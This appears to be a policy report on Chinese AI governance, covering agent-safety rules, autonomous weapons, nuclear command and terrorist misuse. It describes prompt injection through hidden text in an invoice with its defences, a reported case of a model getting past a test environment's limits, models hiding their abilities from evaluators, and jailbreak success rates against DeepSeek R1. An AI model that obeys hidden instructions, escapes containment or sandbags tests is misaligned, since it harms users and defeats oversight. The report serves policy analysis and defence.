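The policy on agents came four months before version 3.0. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Channel NewsAsia, and calls for developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour.

Suppose a publisher tells an agent to remove duplicate files from its archive, and the agent starts deleting the originals. A monitoring program discovers the problem when deletions jump from ten an hour to a thousand. An employee intervenes by pausing the task and correcting the instruction. If the agent continues anyway, the system blocks it by revoking its permission to delete. The publisher then recovers the files from a backup. Recovery is often the hardest of the four steps because some actions, such as sending an email to a competitor, can't be undone.

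Under the policy, developers should also tell users about decisions that an agent makes on its own, and users should keep the final say. According to Huxiu, agents also may not act beyond what their users have authorised. These rules protect users from their agents but do little to protect anyone else. A fraudster who tells an agent to write to ten thousand pensioners has authorised every letter and kept the final say, so preventing that kind of misuse takes other safeguards.

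According to Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a law-firm analysis, the policy sorts the risks of agents into inherent risks, supply-chain risks and risks from use. The supply chain deserves its own category because an agent depends on many outside parts. A company may check its model carefully and still lose data through an email plug-in that secretly copies every message to an attacker.

### An office agent that pays invoices

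A furniture maker with 200 employees might want an agent to read suppliers' invoices, match them with orders and pay them from the company's bank account. The setting is finance, where a mistake can cost a lot of money but usually won't injure anyone. The agent is fairly intelligent in the framework's sense, since it plans several steps and works with email, accounting software and a bank. Its scale is small, at perhaps 300 payments a month. A reasonable evaluator could put it in the middle of the five grades.

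If a software company sold the same agent to 50,000 businesses, the grade should rise, because a single flaw could misdirect payments at all of them at once. Both grades are illustrations, and the detailed rules for the financial industry could lead to different ones.

*从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, would be stricter. It suggests a four-level scale for companies to use internally, with automatic payment at the top alongside medical advice and lending decisions. The difference arises because this may be the most dangerous agent the furniture maker owns, whereas a regulator supervising a whole economy would worry more about hospitals and power stations.

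Suppose an attacker emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay a new bank account. The company has to enforce the agent's limits in software outside the model, because writing "never pay unknown accounts" into the agent's instructions is not enough. Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点* explains that a model can lose track of an instruction during a long task and that hostile text can override it.

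With least privilege, the agent can read invoices and prepare payments only to suppliers on a list. It cannot add a name to the list or raise its own spending limit. The attacker's account is not on the list, so the payment fails even though the hidden text has fooled the model. The agent's authorisation might also cover only 50,000 yuan and expire on Friday. If it passes part of the work to another agent, that agent gets no more power than the first. Huxiu describes this rule as essential when agents work together.

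Mondaq advises against letting an agent complete any payment without human approval. The agent should prepare the paperwork, then the department that ordered the goods and the finance department should each check it in turn, and a manager should sign for payments above a certain sum. The lawyers would also forbid an agent to delete logs or grant itself new permissions, as a system slipping out of control would do both.

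Requiring approval too often defeats its purpose, as with the shipping firm employee who followed a rule by clicking "approve" 400 times a day. Mondaq therefore recommends reserving approval for risky actions, and its guide to company governance suggests checking regularly whether the people approving still read what they approve. The furniture maker, for example, could add a false invoice to the queue every month and see who catches it.

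The bank has duties as well. Caixin's *智能体支付如何防风险？* (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 the Payment & Clearing Association of China published a convention on agent payments under the guidance of the central bank. Its 34 articles introduce a "know your agent" check, modelled on banks' checks on customers, and call for clear authorisation from the user. Licensed payment institutions bear the main responsibility for the safety of accounts and funds. Although the convention is industry self-regulation and has less force than a central bank rule, it gives the furniture maker somebody to complain to if the bank lets an unidentified agent empty the company's account.

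The company also needs a plan for when the agent goes wrong. A monitor should raise an alarm if payments suddenly double, somebody on duty must have the power to freeze the account, and the logs must show which invoice caused the problem. When the company replaces the agent, it has to cancel the old one's bank access and check that no scheduled payments are pending.

By the end of this exercise, the agent has lost most of its payment rights. On the lawyers' advice, it prepares payments and people make them. The company could let it pay small, regular bills, such as the monthly telephone bill, and accept the occasional error. Complete human control would use up much of the time the company hoped to save, and neither the framework nor the May policy solves this problem.

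### A mandatory standard and the warnings of September 2026

The furniture maker can ignore all of this advice today without breaking any rule made for agents. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety that would change that. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters in a report carried by Channel NewsAsia that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard's value will depend on details such as who must approve an action, how a company must test its safeguards, and who checks the results. If it required only written procedures, companies could easily comply without following them in practice.

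Officials were also describing the danger more precisely by then. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments, bypass safety limits and attack real systems. Her warning is stronger evidence of concern than a diplomat's remark about control, because she works for the regulator that can keep a product off the market. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, put the CAC's warnings about loss of control and AI in biology in the headline of its 10 September issue.

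The problem affects Chinese models as well as American ones. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by Channel NewsAsia.

The September report that Samm Sacks likened to Western work goes beyond badly managed office software to discuss a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because its publisher is linked to the CAC, the report is a better guide to official thinking than an academic paper would be. But it is a study, so developers are not required to follow it.

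Other official researchers have been less worried. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China describes a safety report from a major state-linked think tank. Its researchers accepted that human-level AI could escape control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. The September report may mean that opinion has shifted, especially after the summer's incidents, or that the two institutions disagree.

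### Thresholds, stopping and proof

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 proposed that developers register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but it didn't specify the threshold. Version 3.0 made the level of intelligence a factor in grading, but the principle itself again gave no figure. Two laboratories with equally capable models could therefore reach different conclusions about how dangerous the models are, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

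A usable threshold would name a test and a result. For example, extra safeguards could apply to any model that copies itself to another computer in one of twenty supervised attempts. Without a number, the developer and the regulator have to argue about the danger after the model already exists, when the company has spent the money and wants to sell. There are also good arguments against fixed numbers, because they go out of date quickly and a developer can aim to score just below the threshold. Chinese researchers can already measure models against thresholds. Concordia AI runs a public monitor of advanced models, and in August 2026 AI Safety in China reported that several had crossed a key threshold. However, Concordia is a social enterprise, and crossing its threshold triggers no legal duty.

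The framework also does not require anyone to stop developing a dangerous model, and in its present form it could not, since TC260 can only make recommendations. Channel NewsAsia contrasts China's approach with calls in the West to slow or pause work on the most capable models until better safeguards exist. Chinese regulators rely on duties for developers, standards, security assessments and outside testing, while the government promotes the use of AI in every industry.

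In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and they released many of them after the rules took effect that August. This is good evidence that the state can delay a launch, and a Chinese official might argue from it that no written duty is needed. The delay is weaker evidence that anyone would halt a training run, because the companies could keep improving their models during the wait, and those models were far less capable than today's. An unwritten power also works only if officials notice the danger in time, and a laboratory has little reason to report a worrying result when no rule requires it to.

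The hardest gap to close is the lack of proof that the safeguards work. In version 3.0, TC260 accepts that models able to recognise a test and hide their abilities raise new problems for safety evaluation and for people's ability to interrupt a system. A good test result may mean that the model is safe or that it hid its abilities, so a single assessment by the developer before release cannot provide that proof.

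Safeguards outside the model are easier to check. Testers could send the furniture maker's agent a thousand invoices with hidden instructions and count how many payments reached the wrong account. They could repeat the test after every update and publish the failures. This would not cover a model that can break out of the software containing it, as in TC260's examples. The think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority also evaluated coding models and found that most lacked adequate protection against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

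China's preference for open-weight models makes all these problems harder. Independent testers can inspect open models, and TC260 complains that closed ones are difficult to audit. But it also acknowledges that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw in a model that a million people had downloaded, it could publish a corrected version and ask them to switch, but it could not force them to or turn off the old copies.

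## Human control over weapons and nuclear decisions

Chinese diplomats have defined human control over weapons more precisely than Chinese leaders have defined human control over AI in general. Their papers for the United Nations list the traits that make an autonomous weapon unacceptable, so a particular weapon can be checked against them. By these criteria, China would ban very little. There is less to check on nuclear weapons, where the main public commitment is one short statement from 2024.

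### China's papers on military AI

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In December 2021 China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI to the convention's review conference in Geneva. The South China Morning Post reported that he asked great powers in particular to show restraint in developing AI weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks states to keep weapons under human control and to make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". It also says that people should remain ultimately responsible for what a weapon does and that no country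 should seek "absolute military advantage".

A soldier who can suspend a weapon has less control than one who must approve each attack. He could supervise twenty drones that choose their own targets, as long as he could call them off. Specialists call this being "on the loop", and call approving every strike being "in the loop". Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's wording fits the looser "on the loop" model better.

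*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted to the UN in April 2025, repeats the demand for human control and human responsibility over military AI. It does not mention stopping a weapon, or even suspending one. China was probably stating its position more briefly rather than changing it, since the submission cites China's 2021 paper with approval.

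### Five traits and two drones

In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China proposes that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these traits:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
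- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

A commentary in Lawfare shows that China had already listed these traits by 2018. The 2022 paper suggests a treaty against weapons that have all five traits, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers. According to Mako, China kept this five-trait test unchanged through the 2025 talks.

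An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. Those laws require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives and explodes. Suppose an army has two models that compare camera images with stored images of tanks and attack when they find a match. The crew can recall one model by radio, but the other has no radio link after launch, which makes it harder to jam.

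| Trait | Drone the crew can recall | Drone with no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, the crew can intervene | Yes, once launched |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks for tanks | No, it looks for tanks |
| Evolution | No, its software is fixed | No, its software is fixed |

China's paper proposes a ban only for weapons with all five traits, so the ban would cover neither drone. The recallable drone counts as acceptable if it can reliably tell a tank from a bus. The drone without a radio has only three of the traits, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper has no category for such a weapon, though China's diplomats could argue that any weapon that isn't acceptable is forbidden.

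If the enemy jams a recallable drone's radio during flight, the crew can no longer call it back. To guarantee suspension "at any time", the designer would have to make the drone abandon its attack whenever it lost contact, but an army at war might prefer one that carried on. China asks countries to take "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" into account, which could justify either design.

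### What the definition leaves permitted

No sensible commander would want a weapon with all five traits, since it might kill his own soldiers and he could not stop it. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whether or not they involve AI. A manufacturer could also escape the ban by freezing the weapon's software before launch, because the weapon would then lack the trait of evolution.

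China says its list is "not limited to" these traits, so more could be added. If states ban only weapons that have every trait on the list, each added trait would narrow the ban rather than widen it.

The usual definition is much broader. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention in either step. Both drones meet that definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people. Its proposal would bar an army from using either drone to hunt soldiers, which China's test would still permit.

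China argues, reasonably, that a weapon can be autonomous in some steps of an attack without causing indiscriminate harm, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. For example, a ship under attack may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, too little time for an officer to approve each shot. This is a good reason to exempt certain defensive weapons, but it doesn't justify limiting a ban on drones that hunt people to those that can learn beyond human expectations.

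The Lawfare commentary warned in 2018 that such a narrow ban could implicitly legitimise the weapons outside it. Mako adds that when a largely autonomous weapon kills civilians, it is hard to say who should answer for it, even if the army can show that somebody was supervising.

In April 2018, China wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Armies could still have built and stored them under such a ban. The 2022 paper refers to prohibiting the weapons themselves, which is stricter but covers the same narrow class.

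### Speeches and votes at the United Nations

Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu went further at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. CoinGeek, relying on Turkey's Anadolu Agency, quotes him as calling for AI to stay under human control and for the world to prevent lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention". The drone with no radio link would fail that standard. But *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), the Chinese foreign ministry's official summary, leaves out the remark about weapons and keeps only a general line about "security and controllability". In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China had made the same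 request in 2021.

China's votes have been more guarded than Ma's speech. UN resolutions on autonomous weapons pass first through the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the voting in 2023, and its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the voting in December 2025. Mako reports the November 2025 vote, and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports the October 2026 vote.

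| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 in favour | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Did not oppose | Against |
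| Negotiations on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Abstained | Against |

The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's final resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is probably a cataloguing error, since a few weeks earlier China had abstained on the draft and Russia had voted against it.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. In early September 2026, the convention's parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China abstained again the next month. A definition doesn't settle which weapons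 a treaty should cover, so China could argue that conditions still weren't ripe. China may also have objected to the General Assembly taking the lead, since its working paper for the convention's parties calls the convention "the most appropriate forum" for these talks (China, 2025).

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for another review conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it opposed the European Union and civil society groups taking part as observers. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. After five days, the parties gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

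Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant also lists Israel as an opponent of strict limits, and Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan as sceptics of binding ones. Neither report names China. Under the consensus rule, China can support a treaty in principle with little consequence while other powers prevent one.

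### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments use a separate series of summits, known as REAIM, to try to agree on responsible uses of military AI without writing a treaty. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not.

In 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI responsibility at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control. His government apparently agreed with the idea but would not endorse the declaration's version of it.

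Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave reasons that Li had not. He wrote that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared that the declaration would entrench Western dominance. He added that China was catching up fast in military AI and needed to keep room to develop and deploy it. He attributes a similar motive to Washington, though less charitably, since he thinks it wants to protect its lead. Jin was not speaking for the government, but a reporter at a Party newspaper has little reason to invent a self-interested motive for Beijing.

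### The nuclear statement of November 2024

When Xi met President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry reported this in their accounts of the meeting. MIRI summarises it as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, which is somewhat broader. The leaders spoke only of the decision to use the weapons, and an AI system could heavily influence that decision without making it.

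The two presidents promised that a human would make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but their statement doesn't cover the warning systems that a leader may rely on. If warning software reported thirty incoming missiles and a leader had ten minutes to respond, he could keep the promise and still order a launch based on a report he had no time to check. The statement also doesn't cover targeting, so software could choose the cities and bases on the list that the leader approves. Nor does it let either country inspect the other's command systems to see whether a human has the final say.

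Early warning matters especially to China because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and to keep that promise its leaders must know whether somebody has already attacked them. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) describes a highly centralised nuclear command in which units act strictly on orders from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. It also reports that China is improving early warning, command and control, and rapid response. The section on nuclear policy does not mention AI, so it leaves open what role software plays in those improvements.

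The UN resolution of December 2025 on nuclear command went further than Biden and Xi had by demanding human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, leaving China as the only nuclear power recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not. The UN's summary names only the opponents, so China may have supported the text, abstained or missed the vote.

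The unwritten agreement between Trump and Xi that Bessent described in September 2026 would cover nuclear weapons too. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi remains the firmer commitment, even though Biden has left office.

### Military work and the official defence

In April 2018, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. On the same day, its air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms, which was meant to assess progress in the technology and explore ideas for future combat, according to CNAS. The timing was awkward, but the contest did not put a weapon into service, and countries often develop weapons while negotiating limits on them. *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation* (Kania, 2020) places China's work among similar efforts by militaries around the world, including those of the United States and Russia.

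At A Coruña, Li said that China would "advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. He promised that China would be open about its policy and would not join an arms race. China officially justifies its approach by saying that it arms itself only for protection and strikes only after an attack. In its 2022 working paper, China adds that military AI can reduce casualties among soldiers and protect civilians. Li also cited the use of military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian work.

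Some of this may be true, but none of it shows that soldiers can stop a particular weapon. Even a drone used for coastal defence could fail to return when ordered. The best evidence would come from the legal review that China must carry out for each new weapon under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Mako writes that Beijing reveals very little about these reviews, and that other major powers are not much more open. He also believes that China is developing many of the autonomous capabilities that its proposed ban would not cover.

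Jin sees the same obstacle to any international rule, because governments will not show rivals their most secret weapons and each fears that the others will cheat. A recall function is even harder to verify because it may exist only in software. An inspector could watch a drone obey an order to return, and its owner could install a version without that function the next day.

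## Misuse of AI by terrorists and other malicious actors

Chinese documents treat malicious use, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as a separate danger because safeguards against runaway AI do little to prevent it. A terrorist who plans an attack with a chatbot, for example, has full control of the chatbot. Governments readily agree that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons, but they agree much less about who is a terrorist.

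### The clause of October 2023

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs devotes one sentence of the Global AI Governance Initiative to the issue, asking countries to "work together to prevent and fight against" the misuse and malicious use of AI by terrorists, extreme forces and transnational organised criminal groups.

The ministry doesn't define any of these groups or explain what working together involves. A government could claim to have done what China asked by sharing the names of suspects, ordering developers to block certain requests, or giving a speech. The ministry also doesn't list forbidden uses, so it is unclear whether a smuggler who translates his emails with AI is misusing it.

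All three groups are private actors, so they exclude a government-employed hacker who shuts down another country's power grid. Elsewhere in the Initiative, the ministry addresses some state conduct. It opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and asks for restraint in military AI.

The Initiative also calls for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". Terrorists can download these technologies too, and the ministry did not explain how to reconcile open access with preventing terrorist misuse.

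### From "terrorists" to "non-state actors"

The clause extends older diplomatic language about terrorists' use of technology to AI. The declaration from the 2017 BRICS summit, which China hosted in Xiamen, called on all nations to counter terrorists' misuse of the internet and social media. In October 2022 the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism committee, on which China sits, adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies, chiefly online platforms, new payment methods and drones. Neither text required a common definition of terrorism, so governments could easily agree to them while keeping their own lists of terrorists. The UN still has no common definition, although its members have been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 2000.

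TC260 repeated the Initiative's grouping in 2024, warning that AI could spread content of "terrorism, extremism, and organized crimes". By 2026 some Chinese authors preferred the broader term "non-state actors" (非国家行为体). In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a report on AI misuse by such actors, including terrorist organisations and transnational criminal groups. The report followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. In October the commerce ministry used the same term to justify new export controls, and added "malicious entities".

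The term "non-state actors" comes from arms control. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such actors. Foreign governments should find this term easier to accept than "terrorists", because they can agree to keep instructions for making a virus from every private group without deciding which groups are terrorist. "Malicious entities" is much vaguer and could include a foreign company or government.

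### Who counts as a terrorist

Article 3 of China's Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since January 2016, defines terrorism as "propositions and actions" that use violence, destruction or intimidation to create social panic, endanger public safety, harm people or property, or coerce governments and international organisations, for political, ideological or other aims. Most of this definition resembles those in other countries' laws, but the word "propositions" (主张) is unusual and can cover what people advocate as well as what they do. An earlier draft also included thought, which Human Rights Watch objected to in 2015.

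Chinese officials usually speak of terrorism together with separatism and extremism, as the "three forces" (三股势力). China, Russia and four Central Asian states committed to act jointly against all three in the Shanghai Convention, which they signed on the day they founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in June 2001. The convention limits separatism to violent acts and preparation for them, but under Article 103 of China's criminal law, inciting others to split the country, even without violence, can bring up to five years in prison, or more for ringleaders. In 2014 a court in Xinjiang sentenced Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist, to life in prison for separatism. He had run a website on relations between Uyghurs and Han Chinese and had publicly opposed violence.

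"Extremism" stretches further still. Xinjiang's regional rules of 2017 list "abnormal" beards, face veils and the refusal of state television among its signs.

In November 2019, UN human rights experts wrote to the Chinese government that the Counter-Terrorism Law and Xinjiang's rules for applying it used vague definitions that could cover peaceful expression and religious practice. The UN human rights office reached a similar conclusion in its August 2022 assessment of Xinjiang, and found that the broad terms gave officials wide discretion over whom to punish. The government replied that the office had relied on lies invented by anti-China forces. In a January 2024 white paper, it defended its laws as clear, respectful of human rights and consistent with other countries' practice.

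China has faced real attacks, including one in March 2014 in which men and women with knives killed 31 people at Kunming's railway station. Any government would have responded. But critics object to the treatment of people who attacked nobody, and pointing to the attacks does not answer that objection.

The Initiative names organised criminals instead of separatists, perhaps because its drafters wanted a list that foreign governments would accept. The omission changes little if a government can class peaceful separatists as "extreme forces".

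### A pathogen and a leaflet

A student in Chengdu asks a chatbot how to make a known virus spread more easily between people. He then asks it for a leaflet arguing that Xinjiang should hold a peaceful referendum on independence.

Nearly every government would want the chatbot to refuse to help with the virus. This is difficult in practice because a vaccine researcher might ask almost the same question. The Initiative defines the danger by the kind of person involved, which a developer has to judge from the words of the request alone.

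The leaflet is harmless by the same standard, and it would be ordinary politics in Scotland or Quebec. It doesn't call for violence, so it should fall outside Article 3. A chatbot in China must still refuse to write it, because the 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit content that incites separatism, in the same sentence as content that promotes terrorism or extremism.

The binding rule is more explicit about the leaflet than about the virus, because that sentence does not mention weapons. A lawyer who wanted to apply it to the virus would have to rely on a general phrase about endangering national security. China's plainest language on AI and pathogens appears in TC260's framework, which is non-binding guidance.

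Foreign governments would face the same problem. If Beijing asked a Canadian chatbot company to name someone who had used AI to plan a germ attack, the company and its government would probably want to help. If Beijing cited the same clause to ask for the name of the leaflet's author, they would probably refuse, and both sides could say they were supporting the fight against terrorism.

### The routes TC260 describes

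Version 1.0 of the framework describes specific ways criminals and terrorists might use AI. The table lists the dangers alongside the technical remedies that TC260 proposed in 2024.

| Route | What AI could do | Remedy in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training; trace what customers use the system for |
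| Cyberattack | Find and exploit vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and phishing emails | Protect the model itself from tampering |
| Propaganda | Make and spread false or extremist text, images and video; run social media bots | Develop better ways to detect AI-made content |
| Fraud and other crime | Teach criminal techniques, hide illegal acts, fake a face or voice to pass an identity check | Remove features that people might abuse; label what AI produces |

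The remedy for cyberattack is to protect models from tampering. This keeps hackers from corrupting a model, but does not stop them from using an intact model to attack others.

Tracing how people use a model is more promising, as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can then notice, for example, that an account has asked forty questions about growing anthrax, and close that account. It cannot see how people use copies they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

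In version 2.0, published in September 2025, TC260 warned of a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to a passage quoted by China Daily. The phrase here refers to dangerous knowledge escaping existing controls, not to an AI system disobeying people. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basics of such weapons, and some systems also use retrieval, looking up documents before they answer. TC260 warned that extremists or terrorists could use both to acquire know-how and eventually to make and use the weapons.

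The mention of retrieval exposes a gap in the 2024 remedy. A developer can delete papers on nerve agents from the training data, but a user can give the finished model those same papers and ask it to explain them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a study from outside China, tested deletion by removing texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models lost no general ability, and they still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the researchers tried to retrain them on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such material. However, they could use dangerous information supplied in the question.

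TC260 gave cyberattacks their own heading in version 3.0. It writes that attackers can now give orders in ordinary language and can even build and spread cyber weapons that act by themselves. It expects defences based on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code to fail, because AI can keep changing the attack. Alongside these warnings about ordinary attackers, it worries that rival states' unequal progress in AI will upset the balance between them in cyberspace.

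### What tests of Chinese models have found

Most published tests of Chinese models use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated method to disguise 50 harmful requests, chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard collection that covers cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. DeepSeek's R1 model complied with all 50. Weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models in this test, as Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, complied with 96 per cent of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 per cent.

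The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a wider gap that September. With a common jailbreak, a later version of R1 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre is part of the Department of Commerce, which has an interest in persuading customers to buy American, but its result is consistent with Cisco's.

DeepSeek's models could be strict on political subjects. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that sells tools for testing AI, put 1,360 politically sensitive questions to R1, on topics such as Taiwanese independence. The model refused about 85 per cent of them. Comparing this result with the other tests is unfair to DeepSeek, because Promptfoo asked its questions directly while Cisco disguised its requests, and Promptfoo found that simple tricks defeated the political refusals too. Still, the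 results suggest that by early 2025 DeepSeek had put more effort into refusing political questions than into refusing dangerous requests.

DeepSeek published its own safety assessment of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. Guo and colleagues rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's, and as much better once they added the company's risk control system, which is separate software that checks the conversation. That system protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but someone who downloads R1 gets the model without it.

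None of these studies shows that a Chinese model has helped anyone build a weapon. HarmBench measures whether models comply with harmful requests, and a bomb recipe can count as compliance even if it doesn't work. DeepSeek has since replaced both versions of R1.

Evidence of real misuse is stronger for hacking. Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told an audience in Hong Kong the next month that people would become able to do harm with models' cyber abilities, and soon with their biological ones.

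### The draft export ban of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need an export licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm. The public could comment until 15 November, and the changes were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). One part already applies, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

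The Chinese export control closest to addressing terrorism would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ban covers only technology that meets certain technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would require only a licence, presumably because defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them. Chinese ministries would also ban exports of certain technologies for handling disease-causing microbes.

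A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the proposed export controls in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious entities could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if they acquired attack technology, and that China would therefore prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

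The ban is limited as a counterterrorism measure because it covers only exports. It stops a Chinese company from sending an attack tool to a buyer in Manila, but other laws determine whether the company can build the tool or sell it to a buyer in Wuhan. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards cyber abilities as strategic assets. On that view, the government wants to keep the tools in China regardless of who the foreign buyer is.

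Commercial motives are clearer in the rules for large models. Companies would need a licence to export the weights (the internal parameters) and other core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists these among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property. No Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by late October, but four had more than two trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

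Popularity and efficiency are poor indicators of danger. A model could enter the top ten because millions of people use it for homework, while a small model trained to design toxins would meet none of the three thresholds.

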